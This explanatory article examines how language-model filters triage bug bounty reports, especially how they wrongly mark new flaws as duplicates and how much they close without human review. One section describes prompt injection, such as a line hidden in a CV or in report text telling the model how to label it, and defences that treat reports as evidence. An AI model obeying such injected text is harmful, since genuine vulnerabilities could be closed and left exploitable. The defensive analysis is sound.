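# Language Models as Filters for Vulnerability Reports: Manipulation, Wrongly Closed Duplicates and Safeguards

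## What is a vulnerability report, and what does marking it as a duplicate do?

A vulnerability report is a description of a suspected security flaw, sent to the organisation responsible for the affected software or service. A programme is an organisation's standing arrangement for receiving these reports, and a programme that pays for them is called a bug bounty. Many programmes run on commercial platforms such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Intigriti, which host the submissions and often supply staff for triage, the first assessment of whether a report is real, new, in scope and serious. Language models now do part of this work. A model that sorts incoming reports, together with the software around it, acts as a filter. The filter can mark a report as a duplicate, meaning a report of a flaw that the programme already has on record. If it does so wrongly, an exploitable flaw can stay open with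 nobody assigned to it.

### From submission to disclosure

A customer of an online shop might change one digit in the web address of her invoice, see a stranger's invoice, and report the flaw. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* calls for a specific title, numbered steps, a proof of concept (a working demonstration) and an explanation of what an attacker could do with the flaw. The platform acknowledges the report automatically, and triage typically follows within two to four business days.

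Reviewers first check whether a report is in scope. Each programme publishes a list of the systems and types of flaw it will consider, and a report can be true and still fall outside it. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 publicly disclosed HackerOne reports. One of them correctly showed that a website leaked a file path, but the reviewer closed it because the site was not on the programme's list.

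The duplicate check comes next, before anyone tests the flaw. Bugcrowd's *Engineered Triage Guide* (2023) and HackerOne's *Hai Triage*, which describes that company's managed service, both put scope first, then duplicates, then replication. This order saves money because careful assessment is slow. At the search-software company Elastic, a typical report takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes, according to the company's *Agents vs. agents*. At the software company Splunk, a report takes two or three hours, or five or six if it is complex, according to Nitu in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*. But this order also means that a programme can close a report as a duplicate without anyone having tried its steps.

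If the shop's reviewer finds no earlier report, the next step is reproduction, which means running the reported steps in a test environment to see whether the flaw is real. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, sets aside a separate workspace for this, according to its public handbook, *HackerOne Process*. When a report depends on files hosted elsewhere, GitLab's engineers build their own test instead of running the reporter's.

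The report then gets a severity score from 0 to 10, usually under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score is calculated from answers to set questions, such as how much access the attacker needs and how much data is exposed. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) points out that a programme needs both the reproduction and the score before it can decide what to fix first. At GitLab the score also determines the payment, and two colleagues must approve an award for a high or critical flaw.

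Developers write a fix, and the programme pays the reporter. GitLab pays part of the larger awards at triage and the rest when the fix ships. The company or a numbering authority may also give the flaw an identifier in the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide by American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, recommends this for flaws found both inside and outside the company.

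The last step, which not every report reaches, is publication. GitLab waits until 90 days after the patch to publish a report. Under HackerOne's default setting, a resolved report becomes public within 30 days of either the reporter or the programme asking for disclosure, unless the programme refuses. Reports closed in any other way become public only if both sides agree, so most outsiders will never see one closed as a duplicate.

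### The closing labels

Only some reports go through the whole process. The rest end early under one of a few labels, each of which affects the reporter as well as what happens to the flaw. The table lists the labels and their effects as described in HackerOne's *Report States*, where a report that ends in a fix earns its author 7 reputation points.

| Label | Meaning | Reporter's points | What happens to the flaw |
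|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | True information that calls for no action; often out of scope or an accepted risk | 0 | It stays as it is, by decision |
| Not applicable | No valid, reproducible issue and no demonstrated security impact | −5 | The programme holds that there is none |
| Spam | Not a legitimate vulnerability, or incomprehensible, abusive or advertising | −10 | The programme holds that there is none |
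| Duplicate | Already reported, or known to the programme | +2, 0 or −5 | It depends on the original report |

Reputation points matter to people who report vulnerabilities for a living. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a high score can lead to invitations to private programmes, and a falling score limits how many reports a person may submit. A person's score may also affect how their next report is judged. When Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of similar reports that had different outcomes, reporters with higher reputations tended to get the better outcome.

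Platforms score duplicates differently. Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons* counts a duplicate in the researcher's favour, because the finding was valid even though it had already been reported. On HackerOne, the points depend on what happened to the original report. The researcher gains 2 points if the programme fixes the original, gains none if it was marked informative, and loses 5 if it was marked not applicable or if it had been fixed and was already public when the duplicate was submitted.

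Reports are labelled informative, not applicable or spam when someone judges that nothing needs doing. A report marked as a duplicate may well need action, but that work will happen under another report number. If the other report covers a different flaw, the flaw in the closed report may go unfixed.

### When are two flaws the same flaw?

The usual test is whether both reports have the same root cause, the specific defect in code or design that produces the vulnerability. In *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports*, Intigriti's guidance for its customers, Anderson suggests asking whether the fix for the first report would also have fixed the second. If the shop needs separate fixes for the invoice page and the page that exports invoices as files, there are two flaws, however similar the reports sound.

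Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* describes a researcher who finds ten places in an application where a visitor can insert commands into a database query. The programme pays for one and marks the other nine as duplicates. Bugcrowd argues that if the researcher had reported only one, fixing it would probably have left at least nine holes open, because each is in a different piece of code. But if an application has no protection against forged requests, fifty reports about fifty pages may describe the same omission, and a single change may fix them all.

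Whether two reports are duplicates therefore depends on the code, and Bugcrowd concedes that deciding often means reading the code to count the fixes. But a reviewer checking for duplicates during triage may have only the text of the two reports. Sometimes the fix has not been written yet either. HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* let a programme treat later reports of a widespread problem as duplicates if the fix planned for the first ones would cover them, which requires predicting what that fix will cover.

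### Two errors with unequal costs

A duplicate check can miss a duplicate and let a known flaw through as new. It can also produce a false duplicate, which is a report of a new, genuine flaw that is wrongly marked as a duplicate.

A missed duplicate wastes time and, at worst, leads the company to pay for the same flaw twice. Pearson and Russchen report in *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* that HackerOne's duplicate check took a median of 94 seconds before an AI assistant shortened it. If that check misses a match, an engineer may spend an hour or an afternoon reproducing something the company already knows about. This work adds up in a busy programme and delays the reports behind it. However, people have several more chances to notice the duplicate at later stages. GitLab's two-line instructions for a duplicate that has reached its own tracking system are to close the entries and leave a comment.

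When a report is wrongly closed as a duplicate, nobody reproduces it, scores it or assigns it to a developer, so the steps that would have exposed the mistake never happen. According to *How To Handle Bug Bounty Reports With ZERO* (Gurcaglar, 2026), the bug then stays in the live product until somebody, often an attacker, finds it again. Gurcaglar's company, ZeroPath, sells triage software and has an interest in this claim, but the claim follows from the procedure itself. Missing a real duplicate is not always the lesser error, since a programme overwhelmed by repeats will also be slow to reach real flaws. But a single accuracy figure counts both errors equally, which hides the difference that matters most for security.

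A false duplicate is hard to spot because its link to an earlier report suggests that somebody is dealing with the flaw. The link can mislead even when the earlier report is genuine and open. Suppose the shop already has a report about the export page, and a reviewer marks the report about the invoice page as a duplicate of it. Developers repair the export page, someone retests it, and the shop marks the matter resolved, but the invoice page still shows strangers' invoices. The team might still find this flaw if it follows the advice of CISA and its partners to look for other flaws of the same class after fixing one. Otherwise, it has no remaining reason to check the invoice page.

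The earlier report may also have been rejected. Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* explains that a duplicate must name its original and takes over that report's state, which may be "informational", meaning reproducible but not going to be fixed. HackerOne describes chains in which one report is a duplicate of a second, which is a duplicate of a third, which a reviewer closed as not applicable. Anyone who opens the newest report sees a known issue, although the chain ends in a decision that there was no issue. If that decision was wrong, each new duplicate makes the mistake harder to find. When a new report reveals that GitLab mishandled an old one, GitLab's policy is to reopen the old report and pay the new reporter for bringing it back to light. This requires someone to read the new report closely enough to doubt the old decision.

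The earlier flaw may also have been fixed already. If the reported steps still work, the fix failed or the researcher has found a way around it. Bugcrowd therefore forbids marking a submission as a duplicate of a resolved one, and HackerOne's standards treat a bypass of a fix as a new vulnerability. Reviewers can distinguish a bypass from a late report of the fixed flaw only by trying the reported steps themselves. If they just compare the two reports, they could close one that shows the fix does not work.

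The reporter is best placed to object to a duplicate label because she knows what she found, but she often cannot see the report it was matched with. Under HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports*, the programme decides whether to give her access to the original, and GitLab does not by default. The security platform Cantina keeps the original hidden. Rao, in *My finding was marked Duplicate and I disagree*, tells researchers that an appeal needs new proof, such as a different root cause or a technical explanation missing from the original report, but it is hard to show that something is missing from a report without reading it. HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* allows a researcher to ask the platform to step in only if she has a positive "signal" (a score based on how past reports ended) and asks within three months of closure. A researcher whose report was closed as not applicable can answer with a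 better demonstration of the flaw, but proving that the flaw is real does not help against a duplicate label, because marking a report as a duplicate does not dispute that the flaw exists.

### A stranger's text inside the model's input

All of this can go wrong even when only people review the reports. A language model filter adds another way for it to go wrong. With automatic closure, the filter closes a report before any person has reviewed it, so no reviewer has a chance to catch the mistake.

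A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. To build a filter, a developer writes instructions for judging reports, adds the text of the new report and sends both to the model as one stream. Prompt injection is text placed in the material a model reads and meant to act as an instruction. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. An applicant hides a line in a CV asking for approval, and the model acts on it as though the recruiter had written it.

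Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers can fix by keeping commands strictly separate from stored data. A language model has no such hard boundary. Inside it, David C writes, there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark the untrusted part of the input and train the model to give it less weight, which makes attacks less likely to succeed, but he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate the problem.

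Vulnerability reports are close to the worst input for such a system, because a programme exists to take in text from strangers. CISA and its partners advise companies to open their programmes to the public and to consider accepting anonymous reports. Elastic ranks injected instructions in report text as the most likely attack on its own triage system, because the attacker needs no special access. Nitu designs Splunk's tools to treat a report, its attachments and any linked page as evidence, never as instructions. The people who build the system have to enforce this rule, because the model has no built-in way to do so.

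A report can also sway a model without giving it instructions, through framing, which is wording or context that biases a judgement. Much of this framing is innocent. Researchers naturally describe their findings as urgent, and *Narratives Mislead* cites the stock phrase "could lead to remote code execution", meaning that an attacker might run programs on the victim's machine. Framing can sway human reviewers too, but they are much less susceptible to injected instructions. An engineer who found an instruction in a report on how to label it would probably read the rest more carefully.

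## How much of the sorting do language models now decide?

Programmes began using language models to read reports because reports were arriving faster than people could read them. At first the problem was fabricated reports, since anyone could have a language model write a plausible account of a flaw that didn't exist. By spring 2026 similar tools were finding many real flaws, and often found the same flaw for several people at once.

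### Why the queues grew

The curl project went through both stages with one small team. curl is a free tool for transferring data over networks, and it is built into phones, cars and televisions. During 2025 its bug bounty filled up with fabricated reports. Stenberg, the project's founder, shows in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that one report described a function that does not exist, a crash that does not happen and a debugging session that a model had made up. On 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying for reports and left HackerOne. It returned to HackerOne in March, without the bounty, because GitHub's reporting tools had not been good enough.

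Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that invented reports to curl have practically disappeared since that spring. In April, reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16 per cent of them were real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before people began using AI to write reports. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026).

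Good reports take longer to deal with than bad ones. Stenberg puts the work at hours to days per issue. Many are also duplicates, because several people run the same tools over the same code, and these duplicates are now long and detailed. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that at HackerOne, where Lee runs operations, programmes that cover open-source code also get more duplicates because many researchers scan the same files. So as curl received fewer junk reports, more of the work became deciding whether a report was new, and a wrong decision can cause a genuine flaw to be overlooked.

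Larger programmes have seen similar growth. HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and 22% more than in the second quarter. October's total was just below September's record. Lee dates the change to February 2026 and calls January part of a "human-only submission era". That can't be quite right, because curl was on HackerOne in 2025 and was already overwhelmed by machine-written reports that year. February is more plausibly when the total jumped.

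Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024 and 2025 combined. The rate of incoming reports at the security company TrendAI had "essentially tripled" by April, according to a blog post quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*.

Microsoft's figures are the largest, but they are second-hand. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) recounts a conference talk by Joe Miller about running the company's queue. Submissions had risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%, but that still left about 2,400 such reports a month. An engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported flaw does not exist. At an hour each, these reports would occupy about fifteen people full-time.

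HackerOne sells triage, and Elastic sells the software its own triage system runs on, so both stand to gain from claims of a flood of reports. But curl has no filter to sell, and its numbers also suggest a flood.

Some programmes responded by limiting submissions. Apple capped open reports after unvalidated AI findings flooded its queue, as Ticong reports in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (2026). Among smaller companies, Nitu mentions that Superthread closed its programme and Winston AI temporarily closed its public bounty. HackerOne now requires researchers to verify their identity before they submit to a bounty programme. Ellis, who helped build Bugcrowd, accepts such limits as a way to gain time but calls them a band-aid, because a flaw is a risk no matter who finds it.

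A programme with a growing queue can still choose not to use a filter. Stenberg has kept working through curl's reports with the project's security team, which has meant longer hours and a worried family, and he wants companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers. Most large programmes have chosen to let models do part of the reading, but they differ in how much the model may do on its own. It may advise a person who decides, determine who reads a report and how soon, or close the report.

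### Advice to a person who decides

Elastic uses a language model to advise its engineers on vulnerability reports. When a new report arrives, a temporary machine starts up and Claude, Anthropic's model, works through eight stages, from summarising the claim to recommending whether to reproduce the flaw, accept it as theoretical, reject it or ask the researcher for more information. A separate run of the model then assesses the report before it receives the first analysis. If the two assessments fundamentally conflict, the system stops and sends both to an engineer. Otherwise it posts its findings as an internal comment, which the researcher does not see, and an engineer decides what to do. Each report costs about $2 to process.

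The company limits the model's role, saying, "We aren't comfortable with an AI system autonomously closing or triaging bug bounty reports." The model cannot contact the researcher, and the key it would need to act on HackerOne is kept in a different part of the system.

The model's advice can still decide many cases. Roughly 70% of reports get no further than the model's analysis, so the system never tries to reproduce them. The engineer who makes the final decision on one of these reports has an argument for rejecting it but no test result to check that argument against. Elastic designed the system so that engineers could decide in minutes, which is also why an outsider can learn less from a person's signature on a decision than before.

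Elastic has not yet published how often its engineers overrule the model in daily use. The company reports that its system agreed with human decisions on 85% of 764 past reports, but people made those decisions without seeing the model's opinion. Agreement on live reports could be higher simply because the engineer reads the recommendation first.

Other companies describe similar arrangements in less detail. Salesforce's *Scaling Trust* presents an agent that identifies the product a report concerns and makes a recommendation. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Strengthening secure software at global scale* announced more automation for checking the quality and severity of vulnerabilities, with human developers still involved. At the bounty platform HackenProof, a staff member and an AI system called hBrain together screen each new report for scope, duplicates and completeness.

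Splunk has gone somewhat further. Nitu's tool can reach verdicts such as confirmed, false positive or duplicate, and must support them with evidence. For a duplicate, it must show that both reports have the same root cause and affect the same operation. If evidence is missing or contradictory, the tool stops. If the checks pass, it posts the verdict to Splunk's internal ticket without anyone's approval. Nitu allowed this after two months and hundreds of test runs. By then, the earlier kinds of mismatch had stopped appearing.

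Whether the model's verdict still counts as advice depends on what people do with it, and Nitu describes that in two ways. In one passage, a person reviews the evidence and approves or revises the verdict. In another, people set the rules, "review exceptions", decide on payments and talk to researchers. If they read every ticket, Splunk's arrangement is close to Elastic's. If they read only the exceptions, a duplicate verdict that looks unremarkable stands without review, and the person who talks to the researcher is passing on the model's decision.

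### Deciding who reads a report, and when

A model can also route a report without judging whether it is true. HackerOne's *How We Reached 91% Automated Routing Accuracy in Exposure Management* describes how the company does this with reports about its own products. A model compares a report's title and description with a list of features and the teams that own them, guesses where the report belongs, and gives the guess a confidence score. If the score is 90% or above, the system fills in the report's fields and sends it to the engineering team's tracker. Otherwise, the system records the guess and a person routes the report.

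A routing mistake sends a report to the wrong engineers, who can pass it on. The report stays open the whole time, so it is fairly safe to let a model route reports alone.

Ranking mistakes matter more when the queue is long. Between April and June 2026, HackerOne extended TriageOne Smart Routing to all its standard triage work. The system assigns each report to an analyst based on the analyst's skills, the severity of the flaw and the researcher's record, and it puts the most critical reports first. Lee says past data helps HackerOne tell an experienced, trusted researcher from a new account that relies only on automated tools.

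That is a sensible way to use scarce attention. HackerOne reports that in October it validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours, and it also uses its data to look for promising newcomers. But a first-time reporter who has found a genuine flaw still starts at a disadvantage unrelated to it, and the flaw stays open while the report waits. Lee gives no comparable waiting time for lower-ranked reports.

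### Closing reports without a person

HackerOne also lets its models close reports. According to Lee's November 2026 update, the company increased automatic closures of clear spam, duplicate, informative and not-applicable reports between July and September. It did this in stages, and only where its agents (models that can act as well as produce text) had proved more accurate than the company's baseline. Lee credits the agents with "processing close to 50% of the total volume" while matching or beating human analysts on these simpler verdicts.

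Lee's 50% figure covers all four labels together, and Lee gives no separate figure for duplicates. "Processing" could also include reports on which an agent did most of the work and a person confirmed the result. So the share of HackerOne's reports that close before any person has read them may be anything up to about half, and the share that close this way as duplicates is smaller by an unknown amount. Even a small share would be a lot of reports on a platform of this size.

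HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, a guide for customers of the company's triage service, describes how an agent reviews each report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes of submission. The agent may send the report straight to the staff who validate flaws, or queue it for an intake analyst, who can see the agent's assessment. If it has enough information and confidence, it may instead act by itself, either asking the researcher for more information or closing the report under any of the four labels. The automated messages come from an account marked as a bot, and a comment from the researcher sends the report back to a person.

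According to the same guide, the agent does not override an analyst's judgement on whether a report is valid. This limit doesn't apply when the agent closes a report by itself, because no analyst has made a judgement to override.

HackerOne's other documentation gives a different impression. *Agentic Signal Enrichment*, still online in late November 2026, describes a tool that compares new reports with old ones and recommends an outcome, which a person must review and apply. It states that duplicate detection "never closes automatically" and that "humans retain full control".

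The two guides might both be accurate. They use different names for the automation they describe, and one kind could be limited to suggestions while the other is allowed to close reports. But HackerOne offers the suggestion tool to every customer of its triage service, which is also where the automatic closures happen. A security manager who read only the guide to the suggestion tool would reasonably conclude that a person had to agree before any report to the company was closed as a duplicate, but by November that was no longer a safe conclusion.

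The change also came quickly. At the end of May, Lee described the company's agents, including one for finding duplicates, as a way to free people for "the judgment calls that only humans can make". The company was phasing in automatic closures from July. According to Ellis, Bugcrowd and many others had built their queues on the principle that a real vulnerability should never be dismissed, which in practice meant having a skilled person spend some time on every plausible report. With automatic closure, reports that a model classifies as clear-cut no longer get that time.

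Some public code repositories use a slower version of the same idea for ordinary bug reports. In 2025 Anthropic set up such a system for Claude Code, its programming assistant. A model searches for earlier reports of the same problem and posts the likely matches as a comment. If nobody replies within three days and the report's author has not given the comment a thumbs-down, a script closes the new report as a duplicate.

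This lets the author object before the closure, whereas HackerOne's researchers object afterwards. It also treats silence as agreement, though people may not reply for other reasons, such as being on holiday or losing interest in the software. Most such reports are unrelated to security, and projects generally ask people to report vulnerabilities privately. But Stenberg finds that both AI tools and human reporters are bad at telling an ordinary bug from a vulnerability. Some security flaws will therefore arrive in the public queue from people who don't recognize them as vulnerabilities and have little reason to contest a closure.

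### One filter behind another

Elastic promises that a person decides on every report, but it openly states that its system receives only the reports that HackerOne's AI has already marked for validation. Elastic does this to avoid paying to repeat HackerOne's work. Reports therefore pass through two filters, and Elastic's rule about human decisions applies to the second.

HackerOne's agent, the first filter, passes uncertain cases to an intake analyst, so a person sees some of the reports that stop there. Others may be closed automatically, and those never reach Elastic's model or the engineer who reads its advice. Elastic has not published how many of its 1,390 reports passed the first filter.

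Elastic published its account on 4 August 2026, when its system had been running for several weeks. HackerOne was phasing in automatic closures that same summer, so the filter in front of Elastic's system may have been gaining the power to close reports while Elastic was explaining why no AI system should have it. A customer's rule that people make the decisions can come to apply to fewer reports without the customer changing anything.

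Whoever runs the second filter also cannot detect errors made at the first. Suppose the online shop with the leaking invoices receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 describe new and genuine flaws. The platform's filter closes 500 of the reports, including 5 of those 50. The shop's engineers read the other 500 carefully and find all 45 remaining genuine flaws. Their records show no missed flaws, although the programme has lost one real flaw in ten. Neither more careful reading by the engineers nor a better model at the second stage would recover the five.

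Elastic's plan to add its engineers' decisions to the data it uses to adjust its system would not correct this either. The engineers will judge only the reports that reach them, so the new data will include no reports that the first filter wrongly closed unless someone reviews the closed reports and adds them.

HackerOne's suggestion tool comes with an agent that tries to reproduce certain kinds of flaw in an isolated browser, following the reporter's steps and recording screenshots. It handles only flaws it can reach without logging in, so a report about invoices behind a customer login would come back as inconclusive. As in human triage, reproduction comes after the duplicate check, so a report stopped there gets no automated test either.

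## How does a language model judge that two reports describe the same flaw?

The duplicate check comes before anyone tries the reported steps, so a filter has to decide mostly from text. A programme that has run for years may hold thousands of old reports, and having a language model compare each new report with all of them would be slow and expensive. Most systems therefore split the work into retrieval and judgement. In retrieval, a cheap search picks out a few old reports that resemble the new one. In judgement, a language model reads the new report beside each candidate and decides whether both describe the same flaw.

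Retrieval can greatly reduce the number of pairs the model has to read. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) needed to match ordinary software bugs found by AI coding agents with bugs already on a list. In one test, retrieval cut 17,177 possible pairs to about 470, or 2.7%.

### Retrieval

People describe the same flaw in different ways, so searching for shared words is not enough. Pearson and Russchen point out that one researcher writes a single sentence, another writes a long explanation, and a third attaches a video. HackerOne's *Agentic Duplicate Detection* describes a search that looks for shared keywords, compares technical details such as the affected web address and the method of attack, and looks for similar meaning even where the wording differs.

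Searches by meaning usually use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) used an OpenAI model that turns each text into 3,072 numbers, but kept only the first 64 because that model puts the most important information at the front.

Such a list can be pictured as an arrow pointing in some direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely the arrows for two texts, a and b, agree:

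cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the arrow, √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²). Because the formula divides by the lengths, the result depends only on the arrows' directions. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if each text had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would give 0.

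The system then needs a cut-off, a score above which an old report becomes a candidate. After checking a sample of pairs by hand, Zheng and colleagues used 0.8 to retrieve past HackerOne reports as examples for a model. Paina and colleagues used 0.57 for bug descriptions. The two values aren't comparable, because the teams used different embedding models and different texts. A programme that changes its embedding model therefore has to set its cut-off again.

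Other systems send the language model a fixed number of candidates instead. *TianoForge* (Siavash, Boult and Moin, 2026) describes a tool that sorts bug reports for firmware, the software that starts a computer. The tool ranks old reports with an embedding search and again with a keyword search. It gives each report 1 / (60 + its rank) points for each search, then sends the five reports with the highest totals to the language model.

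Two reports can receive a high similarity score without describing the same flaw. Zheng and colleagues give an example of two closely similar reports about clickjacking, a trick in which a hostile site displays another site inside its own page to capture the visitor's clicks. One report concerned a Palo Alto Software website and the other a Kubernetes website. Both sites lacked the same protective setting, but fixing one would not have fixed the other. A search limited to one programme's history would never pair these two reports, but it could still pair two reports of the same type of flaw on different pages of one site.

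### Judgement

The model's decision depends heavily on the question its developers ask. In PROBE, the model receives both descriptions with the relevant lines of code and must determine whether fixing the root cause of either bug would also resolve the other. Anderson recommends nearly the same test to Intigriti's customers. The model is not given the similarity scores, so a high score cannot influence its answer.

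TianoForge's instructions are more cautious. Two reports count as duplicates only if they have the same root cause in the same component. A shared topic is not enough, and when in doubt, the model must answer that the report is not a duplicate. A review prompt published in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) is stricter and requires the same vulnerability at the same location in the same file. Under that rule, the ten database holes in Bugcrowd's example would remain ten findings. The model must also read the source code and trace how it runs, so the filter needs access to the code.

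Some developers use several models. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes an automated system for finding and patching flaws whose score falls if it submits duplicates. If two findings crash the program at the same line, the system treats them as duplicates. Otherwise, three language models compare the crash reports, and at least two must agree before the system marks a duplicate. If each model wrongly matched 10% of pairs of different flaws, and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would wrongly match only 2.8%. But the same sentence often misleads several models, and then the vote helps much less.

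The shortcut for crashes at the same line may merge reports of different bugs. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) shows two crash reports from the programming tool Eclipse that developers filed under different bugs. Both had the same type of error in the same function, and they shared 27 consecutive steps further down the stack trace. A rule based on where the crash occurred would probably merge them before a language model could compare them.

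HackerOne has published less about how its agent decides. According to Pearson and Russchen, the agent compares payloads (the input that triggers a flaw), metadata and the categories a report falls under in two public catalogues, CWE for types of weakness and CAPEC for types of attack. It then shows the analyst a confidence score and a short explanation. A shared category is weak evidence of a duplicate, since all ten of Bugcrowd's database holes would fall under the same one. *HackerOne*, a case study by Alias Robotics, which promotes its own security framework, adds that HackerOne's engineers tried grouping reports by their embeddings before they built the agent.

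### One invoice page, two flaws

Suppose the online shop received a report in March titled "Invoice page shows other customers' invoices". The reporter had changed a digit in the web address and seen a stranger's invoice. The code looks up an invoice by its number without checking whether it belongs to the customer asking for it.

In June, another customer reports "Invoice page shows another customer's invoice". She opened her own invoice in the normal way, without changing anything, and saw somebody else's. The shop's server keeps copies of recently viewed pages to save work, and it sometimes sends one customer's copy to the next.

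The two reports name the same page and the same symptom in almost the same words. Their embeddings would lie close together, so the March report would probably head the list of candidates. A model asked only whether both reports concern the same issue could easily answer yes, which would make the June report a false duplicate. HackerOne's *Agentic Validation* describes a tool that shows reviewers likely matches and the similarities that support them, and here the similarities would look convincing even though the match is wrong.

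Nitu's rule for Splunk's tool would treat the two reports as describing different flaws, because they differ in both root cause and affected operation, the step in the software where the flaw causes damage.

| | March report | June report |
|---|---|---|
| Page | Invoice page | Invoice page |
| Symptom | A stranger's invoice appears | A stranger's invoice appears |
| Root cause | No check that the invoice belongs to the customer | Stored pages are not kept separate for each customer |
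| Affected operation | Looking up an invoice by its number | Handing out a stored copy of a page |
| Fix | Add the missing check | Stop storing private pages |

Adding the missing check would not fix the problem reported in June, because the server returns a stored copy without looking anything up. A retest that changed a digit in the address would pass even though that problem remained.

The affected operation matters most when a summary makes two root causes sound alike. In the earlier example, a model might describe both the invoice page flaw and the export page flaw as a "missing ownership check", although one affects viewing an invoice and the other affects exporting it. This difference does not prove that the flaws are separate, because one repair would fix both if the two pages used the same lookup code.

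A filter often can't see that code, and neither can most reporters. The June reporter knows what appeared on her screen but has no reason to know that the server stores pages. If the model has to name a root cause anyway, it may supply the most familiar one, which is the cause of the March flaw. But the March flaw appears only when someone alters the address, and the June reporter altered nothing, so that flaw can't explain what she saw. A model is more likely to notice this if it compares the steps in the two reports rather than their summaries.

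### Moving the cut-off

Now suppose the shop receives a third report, titled "Broken object-level authorisation permits enumeration of billing documents". It describes the same flaw as the March report, but in specialist terms. Suppose it scores 0.68 for similarity to the March report, while the June report scores 0.91.

With a cut-off of 0.8, the filter flags the March report as a possible match for the June report, which describes a new flaw, but not for the specialist's report, which is a real duplicate. A cut-off of 0.6 sends both pairs to the model, which then has to distinguish the duplicate from the new flaw. A cut-off of 0.95 sends neither, so the June report isn't wrongly closed, but the specialist's report is treated as new. No cut-off alone handles both correctly, because the June report resembles the March report more closely than the specialist's report does.

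A lower cut-off generally means fewer missed duplicates but gives the model more chances to accept a wrong match. Suppose the model wrongly accepts 1% of the non-matching candidates it reads and its mistakes are independent. A report of a new flaw then has a 4.9% chance of a wrong match with five candidates and an 18% chance with twenty. The real increase should be smaller, because the extra candidates resemble the report less and are easier to reject. In a system with no judgement step, the cut-off alone decides which reports count as duplicates.

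A language model cannot identify the original report if retrieval misses it. Al Mamun and colleagues make this point about a system they tested, in which a language model re-ranked the 20 nearest reports. If retrieval found 90% of the originals and the model recognised 95% of those, the system would catch 85.5% of duplicates, and a perfect model would raise this only to 90%.

If the original report is missing from the candidates, the model may also choose a wrong one that looks plausible. Al Mamun and colleagues examined 100 Eclipse crash reports with their own matching system, which uses a specially trained model. In nine cases, the system's top ten suggestions did not include the right group, and in eight of those the first suggestion involved the same type of error as the new crash.

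People can accept wrong matches too. In the same study, one of the researchers reviewed the suggestions and accepted a match for 93 of the 100 reports. Of those 93 matches, 89 agreed with the developers' records. Some of the other four may have been related failures that the developers had never linked.

### Accuracy when nobody is trying to mislead the filter

Recall is the share of true duplicates that a system finds, so low recall means many missed duplicates. Precision is the share of its duplicate verdicts that are correct, so low precision means many false matches. The table sorts the published figures by which of these errors they measure. None of the tests measures both errors on vulnerability reports. The studies by Paina, Siavash, Al Mamun and Herter all used ordinary bugs or crashes.

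| Test | Missed duplicates | False duplicates | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne's agent on live reports (Pearson and Russchen) | No figure | 80–95% of positive recommendations correct, with human review | At least one suggestion on 92% of reports |
| PROBE, retrieval (Paina and colleagues) | 472 of 474 duplicates kept | Not applicable, as the model decides later | |
| PROBE, judgement (Paina and colleagues) | 97.6% of matches found | 98.8% of accepted pairs correct | |
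| TianoForge, 75 firmware bug reports (Siavash and colleagues) | One of two pairs found by nearly every model | From none to about a quarter of non-duplicates flagged | |
| Crash reports re-ranked by GPT-4o (Al Mamun and colleagues) | Right group ranked first in 42–43% of cases | No figure | |
| Crashes grouped by embeddings (Herter and colleagues) | 94% "inverse purity" | 98% "purity" | |
| Validity of HackerOne reports, judged by GPT-5 (Zheng and colleagues) | No figure | No figure | 91% of valid reports accepted, 28% of invalid ones caught |

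HackerOne's figures come from the setting that matters most, but they are the hardest to interpret. The 92% is how often the agent suggests an older report, right or wrong, so a tool that attached a random old report to every new one would score 100%. The 80–95% is closest to precision, although Pearson and Russchen do not define it. If it applied to every report with a suggestion, 74% to 87% of all reports would have been duplicates. That seems high, so the figure more likely covers only some of the suggestions.

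It also describes the agent with people reviewing its work, so it cannot show how often the agent is right when it closes a report alone. HackerOne began to allow this more widely in summer 2026. To find out, someone would have to re-examine a sample of the reports the agent closed alone.

A filter with high precision can still lose a large share of the reports that describe new and genuine flaws. The shop has 50 such reports among its 1,000. If a filter marks 400 of the 1,000 as duplicates with 95% precision, 20 of those verdicts are wrong. Some of the 20 reports will be worthless for other reasons, but if half describe new and genuine flaws, the shop has lost ten of its 50.

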